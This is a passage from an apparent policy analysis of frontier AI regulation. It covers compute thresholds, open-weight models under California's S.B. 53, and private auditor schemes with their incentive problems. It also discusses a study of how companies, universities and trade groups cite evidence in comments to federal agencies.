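Unlike the others, the EU threshold depends on computing power rather than revenue. Epoch listed about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, all of which fall under the EU's heaviest duties. S.B. 1047 had paired 10²⁵ FLOPs with a training cost of $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. If the duties cost that start-up $5 million a year and it had annual sales of $50 million, they would take 10 percent of its sales. The European rules are therefore the most likely of the six to burden a small developer, and they are also the ones OpenAI lobbied to lighten.

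### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models had the most to fear from earlier proposals, but S.B. 53 has no shutdown requirement. The framework that developers must write has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so the law does not treat publishing weights as a security breach. Publishing them still counts as deployment, so a large developer such as Meta must publish its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

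Start-ups that build on open models are also mostly unaffected. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train the model. The law does not cover a firm that downloads a huge model and adapts it with a thousandth of that computing power. In the EU, such a firm has light transparency duties.

The incident rule may even favour open releases. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a company that cannot see what people do with downloaded copies will discover fewer incidents than one that runs its model on its own servers. Someone who thinks open models are especially dangerous could fairly call this a gap, but it does not look like the work of closed laboratories trying to eliminate a rival.

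### Private auditors as a remedy

Some critics of regulation want private bodies to handle much of the oversight of AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed scheme that resembles the first version of S.B. 813. A public commission would license several private organisations, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, accept yearly audits and receive protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

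Ball's worry about capture is broader than Andreessen's. He thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, but he expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a single AI regulator to limit products that threaten their jobs. Competing private bodies would give them no single office to capture. He also argues that private organisations would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and that Congress often fails to fund agencies properly.

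Developers may choose the most lenient auditor. Ball's answer is a collective penalty. If an auditor overlooks a serious failure by one client, the commission can revoke the auditor's licence, and all its clients lose their legal protection.

Suppose a strict auditor costs $20 million a year and a lax one $5 million, and that legal protection is worth $200 million a year to the developer. If the lax auditor has a 10 percent chance of losing its licence each year, choosing it saves $15 million but carries an expected loss of $20 million, so the developer should choose the strict one. If the protection is worth only $100 million, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the developer should choose the lax one. The scheme therefore works only if the legal protection is generous, which means that victims give up a great deal. Officials must also be willing to revoke a licence. If most of the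 industry used one auditor, they might hesitate, because revoking its licence would remove legal protection from nearly every large developer at once.

The final version of California's S.B. 813 keeps the auditors but drops the legal protection for their clients. A court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive. This is better for victims than Ball's scheme, but it also removes the penalty for choosing a lax auditor, because companies no longer have that protection to lose. The state can still withdraw an auditor's designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or careless work.

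The R Street Institute uses Yandle's theory to argue for private governance with little government involvement. It reasons that when providers of rules and certificates compete, those that certify unsafe models will lose credibility and money, and it cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as precedents. Insurers are a good example because they pay when they misjudge a risk, but credit-rating agencies fit the argument less well. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings. Reputation is also a weak safeguard against rare catastrophes, since an auditor could be careless for years before anything happened, and many of the victims would never have been its customers.

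### Private auditors as a new interest group

An audit requirement creates business for auditors. In Yandle's theory, they would be like the eastern coal producers, who gained from the scrubber rule without having to obey it. Stigler's theory of licensing applies even more closely to A.B. 1405, which from 2029 will forbid unregistered people to sell the kind of audits it covers.

The law exempts state-licensed accountants from some of the reporting and independence rules that apply to other auditors, if they meet certain conditions. An innocent explanation is that accountants already have their own rules and a board that investigates complaints. Still, this exemption is the closest thing in the six texts to the grandfather clause that Yandle described, and it favours existing accounting firms over new AI specialists.

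Registration fees could add to that advantage. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that the registry in an earlier draft would cost the state between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. That could be a burden for a group of five researchers but not for a global accounting firm.

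The independence rules are looser than they could have been. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during the audit, but under the final law they could start negotiating for one the day after signing the report. S.B. 813 lets the company under assessment pay the auditor at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an auditor may still worry that an unfavourable report will lose it next year's contract. Anthropic's June framework was stricter on this point than the law California passed, because developers would not have chosen their evaluators.

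None of this shows that the supporters of the two bills had commercial motives. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of S.B. 813. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own. A critic who calls Fathom a bootlegger would have to show that it expects to profit from audits. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investment group with roots in eBay and PayPal, supported both bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework" in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026).

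The California Chamber of Commerce opposed A.B. 1405. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because nobody had agreed on objective standards for judging AI auditors. That objection was reasonable, and the final timetable partly addresses it by requiring the state to publish its criteria for designated auditors by the start of 2028, a year before registration becomes compulsory. However, S.B. 53, the state's main safety law for frontier developers, does not require an audit, so California has regulated auditors whose services that law leaves optional.

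### Who supplies regulators with evidence

Standards for auditors will depend on what officials learn about AI, and a common fear is that they will learn most of it from the companies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this fear on US federal agencies, which usually have to invite written comments before they issue a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against documents they had labelled by hand.

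They then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, while the model predicts about seven for a trade association and between nine and ten for a university or a civil society group. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of companies. The researchers expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38, spread across several types of organisation, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

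Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. They also think the companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" are inconsistent with how little evidence the companies cite.

Both conclusions need some caution. The comparison holds length constant, and doubling a comment's length was associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a long corporate submission may still cite more sources than a short academic one. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a laboratory that describes an unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing and still tell officials something that no university can. Companies have other ways to reach officials, including private meetings and, under S.B. 813, seats in the working groups.

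Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. This suggests a division of labour in which a company can keep its own comment brief and general while its association makes the detailed legal case.
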